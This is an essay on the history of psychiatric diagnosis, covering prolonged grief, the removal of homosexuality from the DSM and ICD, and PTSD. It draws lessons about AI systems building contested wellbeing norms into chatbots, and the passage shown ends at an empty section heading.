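# What the history of psychiatric diagnosis warns about building contested norms into AI

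## How a diagnosis combines facts and values

A psychiatric diagnosis classifies a person's state of mind or pattern of behaviour as a named disorder. To make one, a clinician needs both facts about the person and a standard for how people ought to feel and function. Since the middle of the twentieth century, psychiatrists have added conditions to their official manuals, removed others and redefined many more, sometimes because of new findings and sometimes because patients, activists or governments objected to the old entry. AI systems that talk with people now make similar judgements about who is well and who needs help. The long history of psychiatric manuals shows what happens when an institution writes a disputed standard into something that many others rely on.

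### The two manuals

The American Psychiatric Association (APA), the professional body for psychiatrists in the United States, has published the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) since 1952. The current version, a revision of the fifth edition called DSM-5-TR, came out in March 2022. Committees of specialists draft the manual, and the APA's Board of Trustees approves it. It lists named disorders, called diagnostic categories, with the criteria for diagnosing each one. Psychiatrists, psychologists, other physicians, researchers and insurance companies use it, according to WBHM's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis*, a public radio report.

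The *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD) is the World Health Organization's (WHO) catalogue of physical and mental illnesses, which countries use for health records and statistics. Its authority comes from governments. The World Health Assembly, which brings together member states' health ministers, approved the eleventh revision (ICD-11) on 25 May 2019, according to the WHO's *Clinical descriptions and diagnostic requirements for ICD-11 mental, behavioural and neurodevelopmental disorders* (2024).

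A good deal of money depends on whether a condition has an entry in the DSM. When the APA added prolonged grief disorder in 2022, clinicians in the United States became able to bill insurers for treating it, and The Japan Times (2022) expected research funds to follow and drug makers to compete for regulatory approval. Jerome Wakefield, a professor of social work at New York University, told the newspaper that clinicians' need for reimbursement puts "huge pressure" on the manual. A category also affects which treatment people receive. One woman in the same story, whose brother had died, had tried antidepressants and two therapists before she entered a 16-session therapy designed for grief. The diagnosis mattered to her only because it led to that therapy.

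The link is looser in law. Courts have to decide whether a defendant is responsible for a crime or fit to stand trial, and whether someone had the capacity to enter a binding contract. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Disorder (Illness)* (2019) notes that these assessments depend on what the person is able to know and understand. A diagnosis is evidence about that but does not settle it.

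### What makes a condition a disorder

Philosophers and psychiatrists have long disagreed about what the entries in the manuals have in common. One case shows how their views differ. A woman of sixty lost her husband six months ago. She longs for him every day, feels that part of her died with him, avoids the places they used to go, and has mostly stopped seeing friends or keeping up with her job.

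Some facts about people like the widow are fairly well established, but they don't settle whether she is ill. Holly Prigerson, who has studied bereavement since the 1990s, found that for most people the symptoms of grief peak within six months of the death. She estimates that about 4 per cent of bereaved people stay "stuck and miserable", with lasting trouble in mood, sleep and functioning. She concluded that their yearning is distinct from depression and predicts high blood pressure and suicidal thoughts. The Japan Times reported that by 2016 clinical trials had shown that a therapy aimed at grief helped such patients more than antidepressants did.

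In *The Myth of Mental Illness* (1960), the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz argued that nobody is mentally ill. If a person's troubles come from a defect in the brain, the person has a brain disease, and it would be clearer to call it that. If they do not, calling the person ill means that they depart from a psychosocial, ethical or legal norm, whereas the rest of medicine uses the norm of the body's structural and functional integrity, which a doctor can state in anatomical terms. In one of Szasz's examples, someone who takes divorce as a sign of illness assumes that people ought to have stable marriages. Szasz concluded that psychiatrists deal with "problems in living", and that it is odd to expect a medical remedy for a defect identified on non-medical grounds.

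Szasz did not discuss grief in that essay, but by his argument the widow's trouble is a problem in living unless someone finds a lesion in her brain. Though her pain is real, the claim that it is too great or has gone on too long compares her with what the observer and society expect of widows. Szasz would also ask who is making the comparison. The norm is her own if she goes to a therapist because she cannot bear her state, but it may be her children's if they arrange the visit.

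This argument is weakest in its contrast between mental and bodily illness. If a mental process can fail to perform its function much as a kidney can, then the failure is a fact whether or not a lesion shows under the microscope, and a doctor could recognise it without any view about how widows should behave.

In *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, the philosopher Christopher Boorse (1977) proposed a factual definition of disease. He defined health as normal functioning, where the function of a part or process is what it typically contributes to the individual's survival and reproduction. What counts as normal is statistical, relative to people of the same sex and age group. A disease is an internal state that reduces the efficiency of some function below that group's average by more than the shortfall that still counts as normal. The definition does not depend on suffering or on anyone's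 wish for treatment. Boorse considered this a strength, because shortness can spoil a life more than a minor allergy does, yet only the allergy is a disease.

Boorse left psychological cases out of that paper, though he accepted that a legitimate idea of mental health must be a faithful analogue of the physical one. Applying his test to the widow requires knowing what grief, or the process that ends it, contributes to survival and reproduction, a factual question with no agreed answer. The result also depends on the reference class. People who lose a child or a partner run a higher risk of prolonged grief than other mourners, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *Prolonged Grief Disorder*, so the same woman might look extreme among the bereaved in general and ordinary among widows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the arbitrary choice of reference class among the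 standing objections, and Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, argued that Boorse cannot defend his claim that empirical facts alone determine health.

Boorse wrote that the distance *d* "can only be conventionally chosen", and added that the exact line is usually academic, because most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard. The exact line does matter for grief, because grief fades by degrees and many mourners will be close to any line a committee draws. On Boorse's view, finding that the widow has a disease would not oblige anyone to treat her, since a judgement that something is a disease neither implies nor follows from a judgement that it needs therapy.

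Wakefield agreed with Boorse that a disorder requires something inside the person to have failed, but denied that failure is enough. His 1992 "harmful dysfunction" account has a factual condition and a value condition, which is why *Defining mental disorder. Exploring the 'natural function' approach* describes it as a hybrid. The factual condition is that some internal mechanism cannot perform its natural function, meaning the effect that explains, in evolutionary terms, why people have the mechanism. The value condition is that the failure harms the person by the standards of their culture. Wakefield later defended the value condition against Boorse, arguing that a failure that harms no one is not a disorder.

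The widow meets the harm condition in most places, although *What are Mental Disorders?* points out that how much suffering people regard as pathological varies between periods and cultures. Dysfunction is harder to show. Perhaps evolution gave people a mechanism that lets grief subside, and hers has broken down, or perhaps it is working normally but slowly after a long marriage. *A History of Prolonged Grief Disorder's Inclusion in the DSM*, a critical essay by a psychiatrist, finds no clear statement of the dysfunction from the diagnosis's supporters. Prigerson and a colleague had answered critics by pointing to distress, impairment and a raised risk of later depression and suicidality, but those are harms. The essayist does think that something in prolonged grief is not working as it is supposed to, but judges this by personal and social expectations. On that reading, "dysfunction" adds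 no fact independent of values. Wakefield's evolutionary reading would add one, but nobody has the evidence to apply it here.

Wakefield had modest expectations of his own definition. He wrote that analyses of concepts rarely resolve boundary disputes because concepts are not that precise. *Definitions of "Mental Disorder" from DSM-III to DSM-5* (Vacca, Mura and colleagues, 2025) quotes this remark in its history of the APA's six successive definitions.

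The APA's own test is more practical. It dates to 1973, when the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer was reviewing homosexuality's place in the manual. *Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015) recounts his conclusion that nearly all the other disorders regularly caused distress or were associated with a general impairment in social functioning. Under the current definition, a disorder is a clinically significant disturbance in thinking, emotion regulation or behaviour that reflects an underlying dysfunction. Distress or disability "usually" accompanies it, but the definition doesn't require either. In DSM-IV (1994), the APA also required clinically significant distress or impairment for most of the individual categories. The manual does not define dysfunction. One critic whom Vacca and colleagues discuss called the result tautological, because the disorder is the evidence for the dysfunction that makes it a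 disorder.

The widow is distressed and impaired. But the definition also exempts an "expectable or culturally approved response" to a loss, so someone has to decide what is expectable. For prolonged grief disorder, the American Psychiatric Association sets a minimum of one year since the death for adults, requires at least three of eight symptoms nearly every day over the past month, and requires that the grief last longer than social, cultural or religious norms would lead people to expect. At six months, the widow does not qualify. ICD-11 has a similar clause about norms but a shorter minimum, which *Feasibility, Acceptability and Clinical Utility of the Bereavement and Grief Cultural Formulation* quotes as "more than 6 months". A week from now, a clinician using the ICD could diagnose her, but one using the DSM would have to wait until a year after the death. *Somatic symptom distress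 and ICD-11 prolonged grief in a large intercultural sample* reports that 3.3 or 4.2 per cent of bereaved people in a representative German sample had the disorder, depending on the diagnostic system.

Evidence alone did not settle either date. *Prolonged grief disorder for ICD-11* acknowledges that the best time-point has not been scientifically validated, although it says there are strong indications in favour of one beyond six months. Prigerson says the APA "begged and pleaded" for a one-year threshold to avoid a public backlash. A published history discussed in *A History of Prolonged Grief Disorder's Inclusion in the DSM* instead mentions some evidence that clinicians did not favour six months. On either account, people chose the one-year date partly for what others would accept. Evidence on how grief usually runs still limits the choice. It would rule out a two-week threshold, for example,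 because that would include a large share of all mourners. Within the remaining range, somebody has to weigh the harm of leaving a suffering person without help against the harm of telling a grieving person that she is disordered.

### From manuals to software

A contested norm is a standard for how people should feel, think or live on which informed people disagree for reasons that facts alone do not settle. One example is how long a widow may grieve before others should step in. *A History of Prolonged Grief Disorder's Inclusion in the DSM* cites a survey of 1,137 bereaved people in which 34.3 per cent met the criteria for prolonged grief on a questionnaire, yet 98.1 per cent of respondents called their own reactions understandable and normal. Anyone who decides that a person's state or behaviour is healthy, unhealthy or in need of help makes a wellbeing judgement, and many such judgements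 depend on a contested norm.

Diagnostic judgements can be assessed for reliability and validity. Reliability is how much different raters agree about the same case, which researchers often express as kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. Validity is how well a judgement captures what it claims to capture. Two clinicians with a calendar will agree on whether a year has passed since a death, but their agreement is no evidence that grief becomes an illness after a year. The psychiatrists who wrote the manuals hoped that uniform criteria would first make diagnosis reliable and that research would then validate the categories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the failure to validate them "conspicuous".

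A doubtful norm does limited damage while people can still contest it. Lock-in occurs when a norm stays dominant because the means of questioning or replacing it have weakened. Long survival alone is not lock-in, since a norm may last because people keep finding the arguments for it stronger.

A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, gets its standards in roughly three ways. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and it picks up assumptions from that text, including those in what novelists, clinicians and forum users have written about mourning. Next, people or other AI models rate its answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If the raters prefer replies that advise a widow to see a therapist six months after her spouse's death, the model will tend to give that advice. Many developers also write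 a behaviour specification, an account of how the model should act, and use it to guide the training. Examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. The resulting wellbeing standard, the written or learned rule by which the system makes wellbeing judgements, may well include a limit on grief that nobody wrote down.

A clinician using the DSM's one-year limit can hesitate, ask the widow about her marriage and religion, or decide that the criteria do not fit. The widow can also look up the limit and argue with it. A chatbot can apply its own limit without a clinician, in a very large number of conversations at once, and she may have no way to find out what that limit is. What happens to a contested norm when developers build it into software that acts on it, and who would then be able to change it?

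## How homosexuality entered and left the manuals

The diagnosis of homosexuality is the best-documented case of a contested norm in a psychiatric manual. The APA listed it in the first DSM in 1952 and voted to remove it in December 1973, though narrower versions stayed in one manual or another for decades. The diagnosis rested on the norm that sexual desire should be for the other sex. Churches and criminal courts had enforced that norm for centuries before psychiatrists gave it the standing of a fact about health.

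### Theories drawn from patients and prisoners

In 1886 the German psychiatrist Richard von Krafft-Ebing described homosexuality as a "degenerative" disorder to which some people were born. Influenced by Darwinian theory, he regarded any sex that could not produce children, including masturbation, as pathological. Sigmund Freud disagreed. He thought that everyone was born with bisexual tendencies and that homosexual adults had undergone an otherwise normal development that stopped early. He did not call this an illness and had little hope of changing it. After Freud died in 1939, most psychoanalysts turned to the theory of Sandor Rado, a Hungarian émigré to the United States. Rado held that heterosexuality was the only biological norm and that homosexuals avoided the other sex because of a phobia, which he blamed on inadequate parenting.

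Drescher attributes the DSM listings to the influence of these later analysts. In 1952 the APA classed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and in DSM-II (1968) it moved the diagnosis to the "sexual deviations". According to Cochran, Drescher and colleagues (2014), in *Proposed declassification of disease categories related to sexual orientation*, the WHO's sixth ICD, in 1948, was the first to cover mental disorders and listed homosexuality as a deviation presumed to reflect a disordered personality.

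The evidence for all this came from analysts' reports on their own patients and from some studies of prisoners. A clinician who meets gay men only when they are miserable or under arrest never meets the ones who are content, and cannot tell whether the misery comes from their sexuality or from the way others treat them. Irving Bieber and Charles Socarides, two analysts who became the diagnosis's chief defenders, said they could cure homosexuality. Their colleagues broadly believed them, though nobody had meaningfully verified the cures.

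Many people supported the diagnosis out of sympathy, since treatment could look like progress compared with prison or losing a job. *Homosexuality and American Psychiatry* (Bayer, 1987), a history that draws on interviews with both sides, describes how homosexuals in the first half of the century often welcomed psychiatrists as protectors, because it was better to be sick than criminal. Sodomy was then illegal in every American state. *A Shrink Walks into a Gay Tiki Bar…* (Hond, 2026) recounts that in 1953 President Eisenhower barred anyone who engaged in "sexual perversion" from federal employment.

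### Kinsey and Hooker look outside the clinic

Alfred Kinsey and his collaborators surveyed thousands of Americans who were not psychiatric patients and published the results in 1948 and 1953. They reported homosexual activity in 37 per cent of men. *The removal of pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality* (Zachar and Kendler, 2012) lists this figure among the findings that later mattered to the APA. Psychiatrists had claimed that homosexuality was extremely rare. Kinsey's numbers were probably too high, since Drescher puts the true figure at 1 to 4 per cent instead of Kinsey's famous "10%", but even that is not extremely rare. The surveys could show little about whether homosexuality was an illness, however, because many common conditions are diseases.

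Evelyn Hooker, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested the claim that homosexuality was an illness. A student had introduced her to gay life in the city in 1943 and persuaded her to study it. *Beyond the Depathologization of Homosexuality* (Molldrem, 2021) adds that she also owed a good deal to sociologists, so her approach came largely from outside clinical practice. For *The Adjustment of the Male Overt Homosexual* (Hooker, 1957), she recruited gay men through the Mattachine Society, an early gay organisation, and heterosexual men through community groups. She excluded anyone in therapy and five men from each group who seemed considerably disturbed. She then matched 30 gay men with 30 heterosexual men of similar age, education and IQ.

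Each man took the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in inkblots, and two tests in which they make up stories about pictures. Clinicians of the time used the Rorschach to diagnose homosexuality, among other things. Hooker removed all identifying information except age from the 60 Rorschach records, shuffled them and gave them to two experts, who rated each man's adjustment from 1 (superior) to 5 (maladjusted). Each expert rated 22 of the 30 gay men as average or better. For the heterosexual men, the counts were 23 and 19, and neither expert's difference between the two groups was statistically significant. Hooker then gave them the records in matched pairs and asked which man in each pair was gay. The experts, one of whom complained about how similar the records were, got 17 and 18 of the 30 right, where guessing would give about 15.

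A third expert rated the men from their stories and also found no significant difference. His ratings are weaker evidence because most of the gay men had told at least one openly homosexual story, so the ratings were not really blind.

Hooker acknowledged the limits of her results. The two Rorschach experts gave the same rating in only 19 of 60 cases, although they came within one step of each other in 42. Nobody could be sure that inkblots measured adjustment at all. She could not say how common disturbance was among gay men in general, because she had screened out the visibly disturbed, but she only needed to refute psychiatrists' claim that homosexuality in an adult was always a symptom of severe disorder. For that, she wrote, "All we need is a single case in which the answer is negative." In 1972 another psychologist, Siegelman, compared much larger groups using objective measures of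 neuroticism and got the same result, which answered the worry about inkblots.

She also pointed out that her opponents could still argue that the pathology was confined to a man's sexual life. No test of general adjustment could refute that, because the homosexuality itself would be the only symptom.

### Why psychiatrists took so long to notice

Drescher writes that American psychiatrists mostly ignored this research and met Kinsey's with extreme hostility. The APA committee in charge of the diagnosis heard the evidence in 1973, sixteen years after Hooker's paper, and according to Bayer, much of it was new to the members.

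Part of the explanation is that the theory held that the people Hooker studied could not exist. In *Reflections of a 40-Year Exploration*, Hooker (1992) recalled telling the head of a psychiatry department that she was studying normal male homosexuals. He replied, "There is no such person." Psychiatrists also saw disturbed gay patients every week, and the gay colleagues who might have changed their minds had good reason to hide that they were gay. Even an expert group that the National Institute of Mental Health set up at the end of the 1960s, on Hooker's advice, could not agree, and its report did not come out for two years. Three members dissented, partly because they thought there were too few data to call homosexuality normal, though defenders of the diagnosis had never had to meet a similar standard of proof.

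### From protest to proposal, 1970 to 1973

In May 1970 gay and feminist activists broke up sessions of the APA's annual meeting in San Francisco. In one session, an Australian psychiatrist was presenting aversive conditioning, a treatment that tries to suppress a desire by pairing it with something unpleasant, when a protester asked whether he had trained at Auschwitz. Kent Robinson, a sympathetic psychiatrist from Maryland, afterwards warned the programme chairman that the activists would disrupt the entire next meeting unless they had a panel of their own. The chairman quickly agreed. Bayer notes that the activists concluded that disruption had worked.

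They disrupted the 1971 meeting in Washington anyway. Frank Kameny, an astronomer whom the federal government had fired for his homosexuality, seized a microphone and declared war on psychiatry. The official panel was calmer, though its title, which Bayer gives as "Life-styles of Non-Patient Homosexuals", was a criticism of how psychiatrists chose their samples. In Dallas a year later, Kameny and the activist Barbara Gittings shared a platform with John Fryer, a psychiatrist who wore a rubber mask and called himself Dr H. Anonymous. He said that more than two hundred gay psychiatrists were at the convention. According to Psychiatric News' *Courageous Actions Led to Removal of Homosexuality as a Diagnosis in DSM* (2019), the University of Pennsylvania had forced Fryer out of his psychiatric training for being gay, and he did not reveal that he was Dr H. Anonymous for another 22 years.

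Activists reached the people who wrote the manual almost by accident. In October 1972 they interrupted a meeting of behaviour therapists in New York. Robert Spitzer, who was in the audience, told one of the activists, Ronald Gold, how much he disliked the disruption. As they talked, Gold learned that Spitzer sat on the APA's Committee on Nomenclature, which was responsible for the DSM. Spitzer had, by his own account, assumed that homosexuality was a severe illness, but he agreed to arrange a hearing.

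Charles Silverstein, who worked at a counselling centre for gay and bisexual people, presented the case on 8 February 1973. He reviewed Hooker's and Kinsey's findings and the later studies. He also described how others used the diagnosis. The Defense Department refused gay people security clearances on the grounds that they were mentally ill, and New York's taxi commission had required a gay driver to undergo a psychiatric evaluation twice a year. No one on the committee was an expert on homosexuality or had publicly doubted the diagnosis. Bayer says the activists' sober, professional presentation impressed the members more than anything else.

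In May, almost a thousand psychiatrists in Honolulu heard Bieber and Socarides debate Gold and several psychiatrists who criticised the listing. Spitzer had said that he knew no gay psychiatrists, so Gold took him to a private gathering of them, where Spitzer recognised some prominent colleagues. Within a month Spitzer had written a proposal, which appears in the American Psychiatric Association's *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973).

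Spitzer based his case for removing the diagnosis on his definition of a disorder, which required regular distress or social impairment. Many homosexuals were satisfied with their orientation and functioned well, so homosexuality by itself did not qualify. Defenders of the diagnosis could still say that heterosexuality was the best way to function. Spitzer replied that if falling short of an ideal were enough, the APA would also have to list celibacy, racism and vegetarianism. He added that removing the diagnosis did not make homosexuality "normal" or as valuable as heterosexuality, so psychiatrists who disagreed about that could vote for the same text.

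Bayer observes that Spitzer worked out this definition after deciding that the listing was wrong. That doesn't make the definition bad, since people often find a principle by thinking about a case they feel sure of. A fairer test is whether he and the APA applied it to other conditions. Spitzer conceded that some other sexual deviations, such as mild voyeurism, might not meet the definition either. The APA kept them all in the manual, and no comparable movement was asking it to remove them.

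The proposal then went through several committees, but accounts differ on what happened at the first. Drescher writes that the Nomenclature Committee agreed with Spitzer. Bayer says that it never formally approved his text, and Zachar and Kendler say that he went around the committee because he expected to lose there. A letter from the time supports the latter two accounts. In it, the committee's chairman, Henry Brill, told the APA's medical director that his members were "completely divided" and that only one or two wanted quick approval. Brill suggested polling a sample of the APA's members. Russell Monroe, who chaired the research council that would consider the proposal next, called the idea ridiculous and said, "You don't devise a nomenclature through a vote."

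Monroe's council approved the deletion unanimously in October. According to Bayer, it did so mainly because it customarily accepted what the APA's expert groups recommended, although this group had no experts on homosexuality and had not agreed on a recommendation. The APA's Assembly, which represents its local branches, approved the change in November. The Board of Trustees approved it on 15 December 1973 and at the same time called for an end to public and private discrimination against homosexuals, as Moment's *Keepers of the Diagnostic Keys* recounts.

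### The referendum of 1974

Socarides and Bieber gathered 234 signatures on a petition for a vote of the whole membership. The APA's rules allowed such votes on procedural matters, but the petitioners used them to force a vote on a diagnosis, expecting most members to side with them. In the postal ballot, 5,854 members supported the trustees' position, 3,810 opposed it and 367 abstained, according to the American Psychiatric Association Foundation. The trustees therefore had the support of 58 per cent of those who returned a ballot. About half of the roughly 20,000 members did not vote. Opponents later dismissed the result by saying that only a quarter of members had taken part, which the Foundation's figures contradict.

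Drescher objects to the common description of this as the vote by which psychiatrists decided that homosexuality was not an illness, because the ballot asked members only whether they favoured or opposed the trustees' decision and, by extension, the scientific process behind it. The trustees had already acted after months of review, but the distinction is narrow. Members who thought homosexuality was an illness had an obvious reason to vote against the trustees, and a majority against them would presumably have restored the diagnosis. Drescher's stronger point is that those who complained that a vote cannot settle science were on the side that had asked for one.

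### What stayed in the manuals

The trustees replaced the entry with "sexual orientation disturbance", for people attracted to their own sex who were disturbed by their orientation, were in conflict with it or wished to change it. This was a residual diagnosis, a narrower category that keeps part of a removed diagnosis in use under a new name. It kept the old code number, with the word "homosexuality" in brackets beside it. The same page of the manual still defined sexual deviations as interests directed mainly at "objects other than people of the opposite sex". The editors admitted in a footnote that this definition was inconsistent with the change, but left it in place "for the time being".

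Spitzer meant the new category as common ground. He told therapists who treated unhappy homosexuals that the change need not interfere with their work. Before the vote, Gold had pointed out in a letter to Monroe's council that the category applied only to homosexuals, although heterosexuals could also be in conflict about their orientation. He also warned that it would license attempts to change people who were suffering from the "internalized effects of anti-homosexual bigotry". He suggested deleting the old diagnosis and leaving the new one for later. Bayer thinks this would have upset the balance on which Spitzer's support depended, so the residual diagnosis may have been necessary to get the change through in 1973.

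The diagnosis outlasted the dispute that produced it. Spitzer and his colleagues renamed it "ego-dystonic homosexuality", meaning homosexuality at odds with a person's own wishes, for the third edition of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-III, 1980). It required a desire for more heterosexual arousal and a sustained pattern of homosexual arousal that the person called unwanted and distressing. Critics asked whether psychiatrists would also diagnose short people who were unhappy about their height, or people of colour unhappy about their race. The APA dropped the category in 1987. The APA's Foundation says that any mention of homosexuality went with it. The word did disappear, but distress about one's sexual orientation remained as an example under a catch-all heading for unspecified sexual disorders until DSM-5 came out in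 2013.

The ICD took up ego-dystonic homosexuality just as the APA was dropping it. In August 1987 the American Psychological Association (1987), a separate body from the APA, noted that many of its members used the American version of the ICD for insurance claims and that the next ICD might include the diagnosis, which it did. When the WHO removed homosexuality from ICD-10 in 1990, it stated that sexual orientation alone is not a disorder, but it kept a group of diagnoses for people who were unsure of their orientation, wanted a different one or had trouble in a relationship because of it.

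A WHO working group, which included Drescher, reviewed these categories in 2014 and found almost no sign that anyone used them. There were no scientific publications on two of them, and the last peer-reviewed reference to ego-dystonic homosexuality dated from 1995. No member state routinely reported cases to the WHO. Cochran and colleagues, who wrote up the review, also considered the argument that the categories should be kept because a diagnosis might save someone from execution in countries where gay sex is a capital crime, but they could not establish that anyone had ever used that defence. ICD-11, which governments approved in 2019, omits all of these categories.

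The old diagnosis also had effects outside medicine. According to Psychiatric News, the United States government was still refusing entry to homosexuals on grounds of mental illness in 1989, sixteen years after the trustees' vote.

In 2001 Spitzer presented interviews with two hundred people who had undergone therapy to change their orientation, most of whom said it had worked. He had found them through "ex-gay" groups and an association for such therapists that Socarides had co-founded. Like the analysts of the 1950s, who had generalised from people unhappy enough to seek a cure, Spitzer was generalising from an unrepresentative sample, because these groups existed to say that the cure worked. Hond recounts that in 2012 Spitzer called the study fatally flawed, because he had no way to verify what his subjects told him, and apologised to gay people.

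### Did politics decide it?

Bayer argues that the status of homosexuality is "a political question", a choice that a society makes about what sex is for, and that no scientific method could show whether it is a disease. This thesis is more radical than either of the two views he presents in his introduction. The first, now the most quoted verdict on the affair, is that the removal was "an action demanded by the ideological temper of the times". Bingham and Banner's *The definition of mental disorder* cites this line as Bayer's own view, but in the book it ends a paragraph on how the process offended people's expectations of science. Bayer then gives the second view, that of people who admired the APA for rethinking its position.

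Drescher gives the evidence a larger role. He calls gay activism the most significant catalyst for the change, but says the activists succeeded by presenting the APA with research that psychiatrists had been ignoring. He also points to younger leaders within the APA who wanted it to take up social issues. The Carlat Report adds that some of those who won office around that time were gay, including the president-elect, John Spiegel, who kept it secret. Spitzer told Drescher years later that he hoped scientific logic had been part of his own motivation, but that "a large part of it was just feeling that they were right!"

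The dates support Drescher on one point and Bayer on another. The protests can explain why the APA acted in 1973, but new evidence cannot, because nobody made a decisive discovery that year. The evidence still mattered once the committee had to listen. If Hooker's experts had easily identified the gay men and rated most of them maladjusted, Silverstein would have had a much weaker case, and Spitzer could hardly have written that many homosexuals showed no impairment.

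The evidence could not settle the step from "these people are well adjusted" to "this is not a disorder". A psychiatrist could accept all of Hooker's numbers and still say that failing to desire the other sex was a defect in itself. Spitzer's definition ruled this out by requiring distress or impairment, but the case for adopting it was partly a judgement about what psychiatry is for. He came close to saying so in 1981, when he argued in *The diagnostic status of homosexuality in DSM-III* that the dispute was over a value judgement about heterosexuality, a position close to Bayer's.

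Bingham and Banner doubt that any definition of mental disorder can reliably exclude homosexuality. They tested whether the leading definitions would do so even in a society that condemns it. Boorse accepts that his would not reliably do so, because homosexuality may reduce reproduction. Wakefield's requires harm by the standards of the person's culture, and a hostile culture will regard homosexuality as harmful. Spitzer's has a similar weakness, because distress will regularly accompany homosexuality where neighbours and police mistreat gay people, and a careless reader of his rule would then find a disorder. Spitzer could apply it as he did in 1973 because he had met gay people who were doing well, and because activists had persuaded him that much of the remaining distress came from how others treated gay people.

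Zachar and Kendler answer the complaint that science should not proceed by ballot by comparing the referendum with the International Astronomical Union's 2006 vote to remove Pluto from the list of planets. An earlier working group had split among three options, with seven members for each. The union then adopted a definition that requires a planet to have cleared other bodies from the neighbourhood of its orbit, which Pluto has not done. Only a few hundred of the union's 9,000 members were still at the conference to vote, and more than 300 people signed a petition against the result. Nobody disputed Pluto's size or orbit; the vote was about how to use the word "planet". Zachar and Kendler think a vote is a reasonable way to settle such a question when the evidence does not compel an answer and the decision cannot wait. Scientists do something similar when they review grant applications.

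Zachar and Kendler would still rather leave such decisions to well-informed experts who consult widely and whose procedure others accept as fair. Choosing those experts is difficult. In 1973 many specialists on homosexuality had built careers on treating it, while the committee that was less invested in the diagnosis knew little about the subject. Testimony from people who had neither problem broke the deadlock, but the APA had no procedure for hearing them until they disrupted its meetings.

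Zachar and Kendler acknowledge that the comparison with Pluto fails in one respect. Pluto is the same whatever astronomers call it, but being gay is a different experience where doctors regard it as an illness. Silverstein had told the committee that gay people learned from their first feelings onwards that their love was sick, and that many came to wonder how anybody could love them. Some of the unhappiness that analysts had recorded as a symptom may have come from the diagnosis.

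## Other diagnoses that were added, removed or redefined

The dispute over homosexuality is the usual example of politics in psychiatric diagnosis, but it could mislead if taken alone. The outsiders in that dispute wanted a diagnosis removed, most of the research supported them, and few psychiatrists would now reverse the result. In other disputes, the outsiders wanted a diagnosis added, or the people with the most at stake disagreed with one another.

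### Post-traumatic stress disorder

People with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) keep reliving a terrifying event, avoid reminders of it and stay on edge, sometimes for years. DSM-I and DSM-II had no diagnosis for such a lasting reaction. *Steering the Helm of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Diagnosis and Treatment* notes that they had categories such as "gross stress reaction" for the acute effects of trauma. Psychotherapy Networker's *The Politics of PTSD* recounts that if a patient did not recover soon after the stress ended, DSM-II directed the clinician to diagnose some other mental disorder. This implied that the weakness had been in the patient all along. The Veterans Administration (VA), which ran hospitals for former American soldiers, assumed that a psychiatric problem appearing more than a year after discharge had nothing to do with military service, but many Vietnam veterans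 broke down later than that.

The contested norm here was how much horror a healthy person should be able to bear. In *The Traumatic Event in the Age of PTSD*, Bar-Haim (2026) reports that West German psychiatrists had applied the same norm to Holocaust survivors, and that some suggested the survivors' childhoods and family lives had predisposed them to suffer. In 1963 the psychoanalyst Kurt Eissler asked bitterly how many of their children's murders a person had to endure without symptoms to count as having a normal constitution.

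In December 1970 the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, an opponent of the Vietnam War, helped start weekly discussion groups for veterans in New York. His colleague Chaim Shatan began writing about a "post-Vietnam syndrome" in 1972. Two years later, a New Jersey public defender tried to argue that a veteran accused of damaging property had a war neurosis, and the judge replied that no such diagnosis existed. Shatan sent the lawyer to Robert Spitzer, who was preparing DSM-III, and learned that Spitzer had no plans to include such a diagnosis. Shatan and Lifton then formed a working group to lobby the APA with veterans, church groups, antiwar activists and psychiatrists who had studied concentration-camp survivors.

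Spitzer eventually agreed to set up a committee. According to The VVA Veteran, its members included Jack Smith, a Vietnam veteran and social worker. In January 1978 the committee accepted a description that fitted both combat veterans and Holocaust survivors, according to *For PTSD Care, It's a Long Way From Vietnam to Iraq*. The diagnosis appeared in DSM-III in 1980.

The campaigners had research as well as testimony. *Development of the new CPTSD diagnosis for ICD-11* gives as much weight to the psychiatrist Mardi Horowitz as to the campaigners. He had described "stress response syndromes" in detail and supported this with a large programme of studies. But Wessely (2005), in *War stories*, points out that most of the professionals behind the diagnosis were open about their opposition to the war, and that some of the veterans who told them their stories must have known this. Staff at two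 VA hospitals told Horowitz in 1969 that Vietnam veterans did not spontaneously report such syndromes. After he and a colleague ran an educational programme there, the staff reported new cases at every conference. The staff may have learned to notice something real, or they and their patients may have learned what to say.

Wessely also discusses a check of military records by the psychologist Christopher Frueh. Of 100 men in a VA programme for combat-related PTSD, 41 had documented exposure to combat. Another 32 had held jobs that made combat highly unlikely, and five had never been to Vietnam or never served at all. An earlier check of 30 veterans in a research study had confirmed combat for nearly all of them. *The Science and Politics of PTSD* (Psychiatric Times, 2012) notes that a diagnosis of PTSD entitles American veterans to a lifelong pension, while a diagnosis of substance abuse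 does not. That gave Frueh's men a financial motive, which may explain part of the difference. False accounts of combat justify checking records, but they don't show that real combat causes no lasting illness.

The APA's recognition of PTSD helped to pass a bill that gave Vietnam veterans counselling centres in their own communities, the first of which opened in 1979. In DSM-IV, published in 1994, the APA broadened the definition. It dropped DSM-III's requirement of an event "outside the range of usual human experience", partly because nobody could say what was usual, and made the victim's emotional response part of the definition. DSM-IV still required an event involving death, serious injury or a threat to someone's physical integrity, and the APA removed the emotional test in 2013, so Bar-Haim's claim that everyone could define any experience as traumatic after 1994 is too strong.

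Lifton campaigned for PTSD to be recognized as a disorder even though he called it "a normal adaptive process of reaction to an abnormal situation". Whereas gay people were losing jobs and security clearances because they had a diagnosis, veterans needed one to win court cases and get medical help.

### Two diagnoses that feminists opposed

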